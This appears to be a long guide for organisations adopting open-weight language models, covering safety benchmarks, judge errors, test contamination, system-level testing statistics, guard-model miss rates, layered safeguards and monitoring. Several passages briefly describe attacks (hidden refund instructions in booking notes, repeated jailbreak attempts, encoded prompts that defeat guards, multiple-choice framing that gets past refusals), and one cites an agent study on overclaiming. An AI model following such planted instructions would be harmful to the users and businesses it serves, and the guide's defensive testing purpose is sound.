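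| Test | Llama 4 Maverick (open) | DeepSeek R1 (open) | GPT-5 (closed) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| XSTest | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Average | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Excluding HarmBench, all four models average between 0.96 and 0.99. On HarmBench they range from 0.47 to 0.98, so an adopter that read only the averages would miss most of the difference. Open weights don't explain the pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored no better than Llama 4 Maverick on HarmBench.

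Some of the other tests have become too easy. Stanford AIMS's *SimpleSafetyTests* and *Anthropic Red Team* pages mark both tests as saturated, meaning that so many models score near the maximum that the tests barely separate them. SimpleSafetyTests also has only 100 prompts. Stanford HAI notes that most models released in 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 overall. An adopter can learn very little from a high score on an easy test, though a low score is still a useful warning.

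Newer benchmarks cover some of the gaps. *aiXamine* (2026) ran 46 tests on 121 open and closed models and found that no single model led on all the qualities it measured, which included safety, robustness and privacy. *MME-Safety* (2026) tested 17 models that accept images, and the closed ones generally did better. But it counted Kimi-VL as closed, although Moonshot AI has published its weights, so the open and closed groups aren't cleanly separated. In *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, MLCommons describes a benchmark for agents that it is still developing. For now, a company that wants an agent to handle its email will learn little about hijacking from the four benchmarks above.

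### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A judge can miss an unsafe answer or flag a safe one. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of safe answers that it passes. The observed rate of unsafe answers mixes correct flags with false alarms:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

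true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of a model's answers as unsafe. The true unsafe rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1), or about 3.5%. Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are unsafe, and the judge catches 32 of them. It also flags 5% of the 965 safe answers, or 48, so most of the 80 flagged answers are harmless.

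Errors like these also distort comparisons between models. With the same judge, observed rates of 6% and 8% correspond to true rates of about 1.2% and 3.5%, so the second model gives unsafe answers about three times as often as the first. The correction is also very sensitive to the judge's specificity. If specificity were 0.93 instead of 0.95, an observed 8% would mean a true rate of 1.2%. An adopter has to estimate specificity by labeling a sample of answers by hand, and with 200 safe answers the standard error would still be about 1.5 percentage points.

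The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on the answers in question as on the hand-labelled ones. This assumption fails badly in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark. When Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 human-labelled answers, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones (a sensitivity of 0.836) and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones (a specificity of 0.621). Applied to the benchmark's observed rate of 18.65%, the formula gives a true rate of minus 42%, which is impossible.

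A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. It flagged only half that share in the benchmark, so its false-alarm rate must have been lower there. The labelled sample came from different prompts and a partly different set of models, and may have contained more borderline answers. Maple and colleagues caution against reading their percentages as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough to rank models. That would be true if it made the same mistakes with every model, but they acknowledge that it may not, for example because some models write longer answers or format them differently.

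### When fine-tuning confuses the judge

A public benchmark can also mislead an adopter that runs it after fine-tuning a model. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on five harmless datasets. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests from several public benchmarks and judged the responses mainly with Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta.

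Two of the datasets taught the models to give one-word or one-letter answers, and some models then replied to everything that way. One Llama model, asked for a guide to destroying the evidence of a murder, answered "FALSE". Llama Guard labelled this answer unsafe, although it contained no helpful information. After a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on multiple-choice science questions, the share of its answers that Llama Guard flagged rose from 27% to 49%. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the share rose from 7% to 36%. Vishnubhotla and colleagues attribute such increases to incoherent answers that Llama Guard could not interpret.

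If nearly all of the smaller Qwen model's answers were harmless, the judge wrongly flagged about half of the harmless ones as harmful. A correction based on ordinary, full-sentence answers would not have fixed that. Some of the harm that earlier studies attributed to fine-tuning may also come from judge errors on very short answers. Wang and colleagues, for example, trained their models to sort news stories and answer yes-or-no questions, which call for such answers.

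The choice of benchmark can reverse the result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. It then scored as safer than the original on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on a set of prompts from BeaverTails. The choice of judge had a similar effect on the results for the smallest Llama model. As training progressed, Llama Guard flagged fewer of the model's answers as harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge marked more of them as complying with the requests.

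Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the answers are as well as how safe they are. They measured coherence by perplexity, which is how predictable the text was to an older model, GPT-2. They also suggest rewriting safety prompts to match the format the model was trained on. For example, a model trained to answer multiple-choice questions should be tested with harmful multiple-choice questions, and they cite a study in which requests in that form got past models' refusals. An adopter can most easily check a score by reading fifty of the flagged answers, since the score is meaningless if most of them are single letters.

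### Languages the benchmarks miss

AILuminate Safety has published named results only in English and French. MLCommons still describes the Chinese version as a demonstration and hides the models' names, so a company can't use the results to choose a model. Of the 13 models tested without filters in Chinese, one earned "Very Good", ten "Good" and two "Fair". The results omit three other systems because their providers prohibited testing or asked MLCommons to leave them out. MLCommons is working on a Hindi version. The jailbreak benchmark is in English, as were all of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' tests.

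A Greek ministry that adopts a Greek version of Llama will therefore find no AILuminate grade for Greek. It can't assume the English grade carries over, because Kimi K2 Thinking's political slant differed sharply between languages, and ability can vary too. Stanford HAI reports that several leading models lost close to half their accuracy on a Slovenian reasoning test when the questions were in a regional dialect. Its report lists many newer tests for individual languages, including Czech and Kyrgyz, but most measure knowledge and comprehension rather than safety. The ministry would have to translate safety prompts itself, have native speakers check them, and make sure the judge can read Greek.

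### Test questions in the training data

A benchmark score also loses its value if the questions were in the model's training data. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked 20 benchmarks and found that some public base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, could reproduce whole test questions and the official answers. When the researchers gave no credit for the leaked questions, some models' scores fell substantially and the ranking changed.

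Test questions can get into a model's training data by accident. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes Soofi S, whose developers deliberately trained it on reworded questions from the training portions of 25 public benchmarks. The data also included questions from GPQA, a science test that they meant to use only for evaluation. The developers tracked the model's scores throughout this stage of training but didn't notice the mistake, because the GPQA score rose slowly, as it would have if the model had been learning science. They disclosed the mistake after publishing their first report. They now check each dataset's original publication before using it, and search the training data for word sequences that also occur in the tests.

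A model may learn to refuse the prompts in a public safety test without becoming safer in general, and researchers already use these prompts for training. *TAP* (2026) trained on 256 requests from HarmBench, 509 from AdvBench, another public set, 90 from a third, and about 2,000 paraphrases of such prompts. It held back 144 HarmBench prompts for testing and checked that none were in the training data by comparing the first 60 characters. This would catch an exact copy but not a paraphrase. Guard models have the same problem. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of a security product, concludes that the public sets of hijacking prompts are almost certainly in the training data of every modern detector.

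Keeping prompts secret is the best defence against developers training on them. MLCommons withholds half of the AILuminate Safety prompts for official tests and does not publish its jailbreak attacks, although it built those attacks on requests from the public half. However, adopters can't check whether the secret prompts resemble their own users' requests. An adopter can use public scores to drop the weakest candidates, then compare the rest on a few hundred unpublished prompts of its own. New prompts are better than reworded public ones, because developers may have trained on the rewordings too.

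## Testing the system that will be deployed

A benchmark score describes a model as somebody else ran it, but an adopter's customers use a larger system made up of the exact weights and any changes to them, the adopter's instructions, the tools and documents connected to the model, the filters around it, and the host's software and computers. Any of these can change the answers, so the adopter needs to test them together.

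### Same weights, different behaviour

The serving software, which loads the weights and passes requests to them, is easy to overlook but can change a model's results. In *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend*, Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues (2026) ran three small models on five common software packages, with settings that removed randomness. LangChain used the same weights and underlying engine as the reference set-up and differed only in how it handled prompts, yet Llama 3.2 1B's scores moved by an average of 4.9 points out of 100. With Ollama, which loads its own converted copy of the weights, the scores moved by 5.5 points. Gemma's average shift was never more than one point, so the effect depends on the model. A team that tests a prototype on a laptop can't assume that the production server will give the same results.

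The same model can also perform differently depending on who hosts it. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services that offer OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, and the six services that compressed the model to 8 bits scored nine points lower on average than the 13 that used 16 bits. The competition has only 30 problems, so nine points is about three problems, but the compressed services also scored 5.5 points lower on a much larger set of mathematics questions. Quick tests of general knowledge showed no gap. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may serve compressed versions without telling customers.

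The differences can be larger when a model works as an agent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), a DeepSeek model running on Baidu's service missed 61% of the items that researchers had planted for it to find, compared with 42% on Novita's. The test covered only 50 runs per host, and different limits on document length may explain part of the gap.

A model's instructions also affect how well it performs. The French site at first ran its open-weight models without a system prompt, and one of them, Chocolatine, needed a custom prompt to perform as well as the others.

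### From a use to a set of test cases

The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a detailed guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies tested real applications. Its advice applies to both open and closed models, but an adopter that runs its own weights has more parts to test.

A travel company that wants an assistant to answer customers' questions, look up bookings and issue refunds should start by writing down what the assistant is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. The assistant might invent a cancellation rule, show one customer another's itinerary, refund the wrong person, or refuse an ordinary question because it mentions a medical emergency. IMDA's guide covers five general risks: inaccurate answers, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and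 vulnerability to hostile prompts. The company can use these to check its list for gaps, but it will have to write many of the tests itself. For example, IMDA recommends no public benchmark for data leaks because each organisation holds different sensitive data.

The best ordinary test cases are real customer conversations, chosen at random and stripped of personal details. They contain the misspellings, half-finished questions and irrelevant requests that staff tend to leave out of invented cases. AI Evaluation (2026), a monthly research digest, reports an OpenAI finding that recorded conversations can often replace costly simulated environments, even for testing agents. A company with no recorded conversations can write cases with its customer-service staff and use a model to produce variations.

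The company also needs hostile test cases, such as customers who pretend to be someone else or a booking note with hidden instructions to issue a refund. Staff should run these on dummy accounts with no real money. To look for unfair treatment, they can repeat a request and change only the customer's name or nationality, much as CrowdStrike did with its coding requests.

Staff will want to improve the assistant as they test it, so they should divide the test cases into two sets. They can use one set to adjust the instructions and filters, and save the other for the final test. If they tune the assistant on the final cases, its score will rise more than its performance with real customers does.

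If the company has fine-tuned or compressed the model, it should test the original version too, on the same cases and in the same application. Otherwise it won't know whether the change caused a fault or the fault was already there. IMDA also recommends testing individual parts, for example by switching off one filter at a time. An assistant can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents, and a tester who looks only at the answer won't notice that the search is broken.

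### Grading the answers and keeping a record

The company should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever the assistant scored. IMDA lets each organisation choose the level, since a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service. Serious errors and usefulness need separate marks, because an organisation that set only one overall mark could miss a problem with either. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) reports a May 2026 test of cancer treatment decisions in which most of the open-weight models made serious errors in 4% to 8% of cases, compared with about 21% for the most aggressive closed models. But the open-weight models were also less decisive.

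An automated judge can grade most of the answers, but people who know the subject should check a random sample, including answers the judge passed. These reviewers should not know which version of the system produced each answer. If they often disagree with the judge, the company needs to fix the judge before relying on its scores.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the company should also run some cases several times. If an assistant gives the right refund 19 times out of 20, a tester who asks only once will probably miss the error. Princeton University researchers, drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs of 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, argue that testers should measure reliability as well as accuracy.

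Finally, the company should record exactly what it tested. Masoudian and colleagues recommend reporting the serving software, its version and all the generation settings. The company should also record a digital fingerprint of the weight file, the full text of the instructions, the versions of the filters and the judge, the list of tools, the host and the date. If a customer complains six months later, staff can rebuild the system and see whether it fails in the same way.

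### What a clean test allows an adopter to conclude

A test with no failures does not show that a system never fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The table applies this to an assistant that handles 80,000 exchanges a day, as Airbnb's does.

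| Tests without a failure | Failure rate could still be up to | Failures a day could still be up to |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 7,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 2,400 |
| 300 | 1% | 800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 80 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 8 |

IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a broad one, which is enough to find common faults but not rare ones. Detecting a 0.01% failure rate with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 prompts, far more than the roughly 10,000 given in IMDA's guide. With 10,000 prompts, the chance of seeing at least one such failure is only 63%, and raising it to 95% takes about 30,000.

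Small tests also reject good systems. Suppose the travel company will launch only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of answers contain a serious error. With 300 test cases, it can allow at most one failure, and an assistant with a true error rate of 1% would pass only about one time in five. With 1,000 cases, it can allow 12 failures, and the same assistant would pass about four times in five.

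These calculations assume that the test cases are a random sample of the requests the system will receive, that the cases are independent, that the grading is correct and that the system stays the same. Reworded versions of the same question are not independent. If 300 cases are really 30 questions with ten wordings each, and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.5, they provide about as much information as 55 independent cases. The upper bound after a test with no failures is then about 5.5% instead of 1%.

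ExecutiveGov explains that NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 300 questions ten times gives a better estimate of the first but adds little information about questions the test left out.

### Detecting a change between versions

Comparing two versions usually takes more cases than checking one. Suppose an adopter wants to know whether fine-tuning has raised the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4%. If it tests each version on a separate random sample, the number of prompts it needs for each is approximately:

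n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96] / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a doubled rate. With only 200 prompts per version, the adopter would expect about four harmful answers from one version and eight from the other, and chance alone often produces a difference that large.

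Giving both versions the same prompts can reduce the number of prompts needed. The comparison then depends only on the prompts where the results differ. McNemar's test is a standard way to analyse these, and Masoudian and colleagues used it to compare serving software. Suppose 14 prompts fail only after fine-tuning and four fail only before it. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of those 18 prompts would be equally likely to be in either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time.

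The saving depends on how much the two models' failures overlap. If the fine-tuned model fails on every prompt that the original failed on, plus some new ones, about 390 prompts are enough to detect the rise from 2% to 4%. If the failures are unrelated, the adopter still needs about 1,140. The adopter won't know the overlap in advance, so a trial run with a few hundred prompts is a sensible start.

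### Why hostile users need a separate test

Hostile users look for requests that get past the safeguards. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Software can make 100 attempts in minutes. An attacker who finds a prompt that works can reuse it or post it online, so a failure that was rare in testing may quickly become common.

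Open weights make this easier because an attacker can download the same model and practise on it privately. The adopter's logs will contain no sign of this practice until the attacker tries the finished prompt on the real system. The attacker doesn't know the adopter's instructions, filters or fine-tuning, so a prompt that works on the public weights may fail on the adopter's system, but some prompts will work on both.

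A more useful measure for hostile testing is how much effort it takes to cause a particular harm. The travel company could ask two skilled testers to spend three days trying to get a refund sent to the wrong account, and record how many attempts they made, which methods came close, and whether any succeeded. If none did, the company has some evidence about attackers with similar skill and time, but it can't calculate a failure rate from the result.

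### Tools for running the tests

Adopters don't have to write all the testing software themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is an open-source framework that runs a set of test cases on a model, including multi-turn conversations and tasks that use tools. It can have another model grade the answers, and it has a viewer for reading individual results. The institute also supplies more than 200 ready-made evaluations. Inspect suits a team that can write Python and wants to test an agent in its own environment.

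Project Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, requires less programming. (It has no connection with the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.) The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows a user connecting an application, choosing one of IMDA's risks and a number of prompts, and receiving a grade from A to E. The adopter still needs to set its own pass mark. The example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge, so a hospital that chose open weights to keep patient data in the building would need a local judge, or test cases with no real patient data.

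Other tools check whether a host runs the model correctly. Moonshot AI released one with Kimi K2.6 after users complained of strange benchmark scores. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, the company says that wrong generation settings caused many of the problems, but that it also found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Its tool checks settings, image handling, long answers and tool calls. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, an adaptation for Kimi K2, sends a host the developer's prompts and compares the resulting tool calls with the official ones. A pass shows that the host is running the model as its developer intended, but it is little evidence that the model suits the adopter's work.

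### When to test again

An adopter's test results, like those on a safety card, apply only to the version tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that the gap between the tested model and the one in use grows with each generation of derivatives. Tse and colleagues advise developers to retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, later training, architecture, tools or method of release. An adopter can do the same with its own system.

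| Change | What to run again |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning, merging or compression | All the tests, on the old and new versions |
| New host or serving software | Ordinary work, long answers, tool calls and requests the system should refuse |
| Rewritten instructions | Ordinary work, harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous |
| New tool, or wider permissions for an old one | Every task that uses the tool, plus attempts to hijack it |
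| New collection of documents | Factual accuracy, data leaks and hidden instructions in the documents |
| New filter or filter setting | Harmful and harmless requests, with the filter on and off |
| New language or group of users | New cases that represent them |
| New judge | Old answers, graded again, before comparing any scores |

A short set of the most important cases can run automatically after every edit, with the full set reserved for larger changes, because correcting a spelling mistake in the instructions doesn't justify two days of testing. The short set should also run on a schedule when an outside host serves the model. Gao and colleagues' method can detect some unannounced changes by comparing the probabilities that a service gives to possible next words on 1,024 fixed prompts with those from a trusted copy. It cleanly separated the services running compressed models from the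 others, but it works only if the host reveals those probabilities or the tester can estimate them.

### How much testing is proportionate

Testing everything thoroughly would cost more than many uses of AI are worth. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, set out three conditions from European Union law that an evaluation must meet. It must be suitable, which means it gives useful information about the risk. It must be necessary, which means no less burdensome evaluation would be as effective. And its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They wrote for regulators deciding what to require of developers of general-purpose models, but adopters can use the conditions too.

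They recommend starting with cheap tests and moving to more demanding ones only if the first results are unclear or worrying. In their example, a regulator gives a model a simplified hacking task. If the model clearly fails, it is unlikely to manage a real attack, and the regulator can stop there. An adopter choosing a model can also stop testing when a candidate fails. If the candidate leaks customer data in the first 50 cases, there is no reason to pay for 1,000 more. A candidate that passes still has to go through the next stage.

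A company that uses a model to sort news stories for its own staff could reasonably stop testing after one or two hundred cases, because someone will notice a misplaced story and the harm is small. A public assistant needs enough cases to find less common errors in each language it uses, and some hostile testing. An agent that can move money or delete records needs the most testing, including attempts to hijack it in a realistic copy of its working environment.

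Mougan and colleagues also want regulators to take account of a provider's size and resources. That makes sense when a public authority imposes the test, but being small or short of resources is a weaker reason for an adopter to test less. A wrong dose is just as dangerous at a small clinic as at a large hospital. If a clinic can't afford to test a system that recommends doses, it can use the model to draft appointment letters instead.

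Tse and colleagues recommend lighter evaluation for models well below the frontier, but they are mainly concerned with large-scale misuse. An older, weaker model may add little to that risk but still be more likely than a newer one to give a customer the wrong refund.

Adopters can't assume that developers have already done the difficult testing. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four practices for the particular risks of open-weight models and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none. An adopter can't run every missing test itself, especially worst-case tests of dangerous abilities, but before choosing a model it can ask what testing the developer did.

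### What small adopters can afford

The main objection to this testing is that a school, a clinic or a ten-person company has no testing team, though the computing is often cheap. In the cancer study, the evaluation cost $2.07 in API charges for GLM-5 and $3.73 for GLM-5.1. The comparison of two versions on 1,140 prompts each would use about 4.6 million tokens if each exchange used 2,000, and would cost roughly $1 to $3 at the prices Gao and colleagues found for gpt-oss-120b. Grading by another model would cost extra.

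People's time costs much more. If a specialist checks one in ten answers, at two minutes each, the same comparison takes nearly eight hours. Writing 1,140 cases from scratch at three minutes each would take 57 hours. Long agent tasks can also need a lot of computing power. The full Kimi host check took about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

Small adopters can share some of this work. Ten clinics that use the same model for the same job could write one set of cases, pay for one expert review and run the tests on one common configuration. Each would then need a shorter test of its own documents, connections and host. The clinics should keep the shared cases private. Sharing works best for popular models. Casper and colleagues note that nobody yet has the infrastructure to evaluate the thousands of derivatives, so an adopter that picks an obscure one will probably have to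 test it alone.

Published results can rule out some choices before a company runs its own tests. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 hacking tasks and biology tasks with possible harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. CAISI had found that it refused most hacking requests with a stated malicious purpose, so the wording of the requests probably explains much of the difference. Either way, a company planning a public service can't rely on this model's refusals alone. NIST has also started a programme of independent evaluations on data that developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

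For high-risk uses, an adopter can hire outside testers. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes an accreditation programme, due to start by the third quarter of 2026, that should help buyers identify competent firms. For a related testing programme, the AI Verify Foundation requires specialist firms to be able to distinguish testing a model from testing the application built on it. Any adopter should ask a firm about this distinction before signing a contract, because running public benchmarks on the model alone leaves most of the system untested.

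Free guidance is improving but uneven. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft written partly for organisations that deploy AI, and recommends automated benchmarks particularly when time, expertise or money is short. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) leaves out hostile testing, agents and how to build one's own evaluation, which are the parts a small adopter is least likely to manage alone. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft from August, does cover building one's own evaluation, with a four-stage method. An adopter with only a day for testing would do better to start with fifty real cases from its own work, checked by someone who can recognise a wrong answer.

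## Safeguards, monitoring and updates the adopter must supply

After a system launches, somebody has to protect and maintain it. With a closed model, the developer does much of this work, from vetting customers to watching for misuse. This can take a lot of computing, and OpenAI said in October 2025 that safety reasoning had used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. An adopter with one assistant needs far less than OpenAI does, but it has to build, staff and pay for whatever it does need.

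### One request from start to finish

Suppose a customer tells the travel company's assistant that an airline has cancelled a flight and asks for a refund. A well-protected system would handle the request in seven stages.

1. Identity check. The customer logs in, and the website passes the account number to the system separately from the message, so typing somebody else's name has no effect. The website also limits how many messages one account can send, which slows down anyone trying hundreds of jailbreaks.
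2. Input filter. A guard model labels the message safe or unsafe. Booking notes and other documents need the same check, because a guard can't detect hidden instructions in text it never receives.
3. Model. The open-weight model reads the message and the company's instructions, looks up the booking and proposes a refund.
4. Limits on tools and data. Ordinary software confirms that the booking belongs to this account, that the airline did cancel the flight and that the refund is no more than the customer paid.
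5. Output filter. A guard model checks the answer, and a simpler program looks for card numbers and other customers' details.
6. Log. The system records the request, the answer, every tool call, the filters' verdicts and the version of each part.
7. Human review. An employee approves large refunds before the money leaves, and others read a sample of ordinary conversations.

The fourth stage is the most dependable for rules that the company can state exactly. A message may cause the model to propose a wrong refund, but the payment software doesn't read the message. Filters deal with harms that are harder to define, and they make many more mistakes.

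Using several filters helps, but less than their separate error rates might suggest. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) measured errors at successive stages of a research assistant's work. With GPT-4o, the input check missed 45% of harmful cases and the output check missed 41%. If those errors were independent, about 18% of harmful cases would get past both checks. The real share could be higher, because a request that gets past one filter may well get past the other. False alarms also add up. Rates of 8% at the input and 4% at the output would together affect about 12% of harmless requests.

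### How much guard models miss

Two of the best-known open guard models differ in what they check for. Meta's Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, accepts text and images, and checks for a standard list of hazards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes in versions with about 20 and 120 billion parameters, reads a policy that the adopter writes and reasons about whether a text breaks it. *AprielGuard* (2025) points out that gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the adopter must supply one. In tests of financial agents, *FinVault* (2026) used a policy with six categories, including fraud, unauthorised financial operations and exposure of sensitive data. The travel company could write a similar policy on refund fraud and change it later without retraining the guard.

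This flexibility makes the guard slower. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) warns that gpt-oss-safeguard can take a lot of time and computing, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. OpenAI's service uses small, fast classifiers to decide which content needs the slower check. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for adopters with too few examples to train a classifier, and for cases where speed matters less than a good explanation.

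In OpenAI's internal test, the larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The test was strict because a guard got credit for a text only if it judged that text correctly under several policies at once. If errors were independent, a guard that was right 85% of the time on each of five policies would score only 44%.

Three studies from 2026 give a better idea of what an adopter can expect.

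- *GuardrailAgent* (2026) used jailbreak prompts collected from real use, and a separate set of harmless prompts.
- Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, tested 35 guards, including their own. Their Russian test set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same subject, such as drugs and pharmacology.
- Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, tested 18 guards on prompts, reasoning and answers in English and Chinese.

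Wu and colleagues report F1 scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and Llama Guard 4, which combine the share of harmful items a guard catches with the share of its flags that are correct. They also report that both guards miss harmful items more often than they flag harmless ones. These results and the proportion of harmful prompts in the test are enough to calculate the ranges in the table.

| Guard model | Test | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
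|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Real jailbreak prompts (*GuardrailAgent*) | 46% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Russian requests (Oblakov and colleagues) | 38% | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | English and Chinese prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 35–50% | 0–35% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | English and Chinese prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 14–23% | 0–14% |
| PolyGuard 8B | English and Chinese prompts (Wu and colleagues) | 10% | 9% |
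| Qwen3Guard 8B | Russian requests (Oblakov and colleagues) | 8% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Russian requests (Oblakov and colleagues) | 43% | 2% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Russian requests (Oblakov and colleagues) | 32% | 9% |

Llama Guard 4 did poorly in all three tests, and gpt-oss-safeguard clearly beat it in the one test that included both. A guard's size is a poor guide to its quality. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports that an input guard from the same developer, with only 0.8 billion parameters, missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Guards also tend to do worse at checking answers than at checking requests. Llama Guard 4 missed 69% of harmful Russian answers, though that test contained only about 60 of them.

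The results depend heavily on the test. Llama Guard 4 flagged 7% of the harmless Russian requests but only 0.1% of the harmless prompts in *GuardrailAgent*. When Wu and colleagues looked only at prompts written in a cipher or another encoding, gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 score fell from 87% to 15%. The travel company could reject encoded messages, since its customers have no reason to send them, but a coding assistant couldn't do that so easily.

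False alarms can overwhelm reviewers because harmful requests are usually rare. Suppose an adopter handles 80,000 exchanges a day, and 80 of them are harmful. With the error rates from the Russian test, Llama Guard 4 would catch 50 of the 80 and flag about 5,600 harmless exchanges. Reading those false alarms at a minute each would take 93 hours a day. With the rates from *GuardrailAgent*, it would catch 43 and raise only 80 false alarms. The adopter therefore has to measure the rates on its own traffic before deciding how many reviewers it needs.

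Reviewers can also concentrate on cases where the guard is unsure. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose models and four guards on about 1,400 items from seven public benchmarks. Setting aside the least confident decisions lowered every model's error rate on the rest, though by much more for some models than for others. All six general-purpose models were overconfident, so an adopter shouldn't treat a stated confidence of 90% as a 10% chance of error.

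### Where the protection ends

These layers help prevent accidents, such as a model refunding the wrong booking. They also help against attackers who can reach the model only through the company's website, because those attackers have to pass every check and the company can suspend their accounts.

An adopter's safeguards can make its own service safer, but they don't reduce the misuse that a public release makes possible elsewhere. Someone who downloads the same model from a public site has no login, filter or log on their computer unless they install them. If the travel company's own fine-tuned weights leaked, whoever took them could also run them without the company's filters.

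### Monitoring after launch

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March 2026 as AI 800-4, surveys what makes monitoring difficult. For the survey, NIST held three workshops with government staff and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. The survey divides monitoring into six categories, and the right-hand column applies them to the travel company.

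| Category | Question | What the company could watch |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Correct refunds in a weekly sample |
| Operations | Is the service reliable? | Response times, crashes, failed tool calls |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | Complaints, repeated questions, requests for a human |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Bursts of blocked messages from one account |
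| Compliance | Does it follow the rules that apply? | How long it keeps personal data |
| Large-scale impacts | What are its wider effects? | Whether some groups of customers get worse results |

The weights of a downloaded model stay the same, but customers' questions, airline rules and connected documents change. Detecting a decline in performance requires correct answers, which Rao and colleagues note are often late, expensive or missing. Random checks are slow to find rare faults. If one exchange in a thousand contains a serious error and staff read 100 exchanges a day, they will wait ten days on average to see the first one. By then, at 80,000 exchanges a day, there will have been about 800 errors. A clear button for reporting a wrong refund might help staff find the problem sooner, although, according to the survey, customers often ignore requests for feedback.

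According to the survey, companies using outside services often can't see how those services handle data. Running the model in-house solves this problem, and the adopter can record everything, including the model's activations. But logs can be scattered across many machines, and they contain private information. A hospital that chose open weights to protect patients' notes would be copying those notes into its logs, so it needs to restrict who can read the logs and delete them on a schedule.

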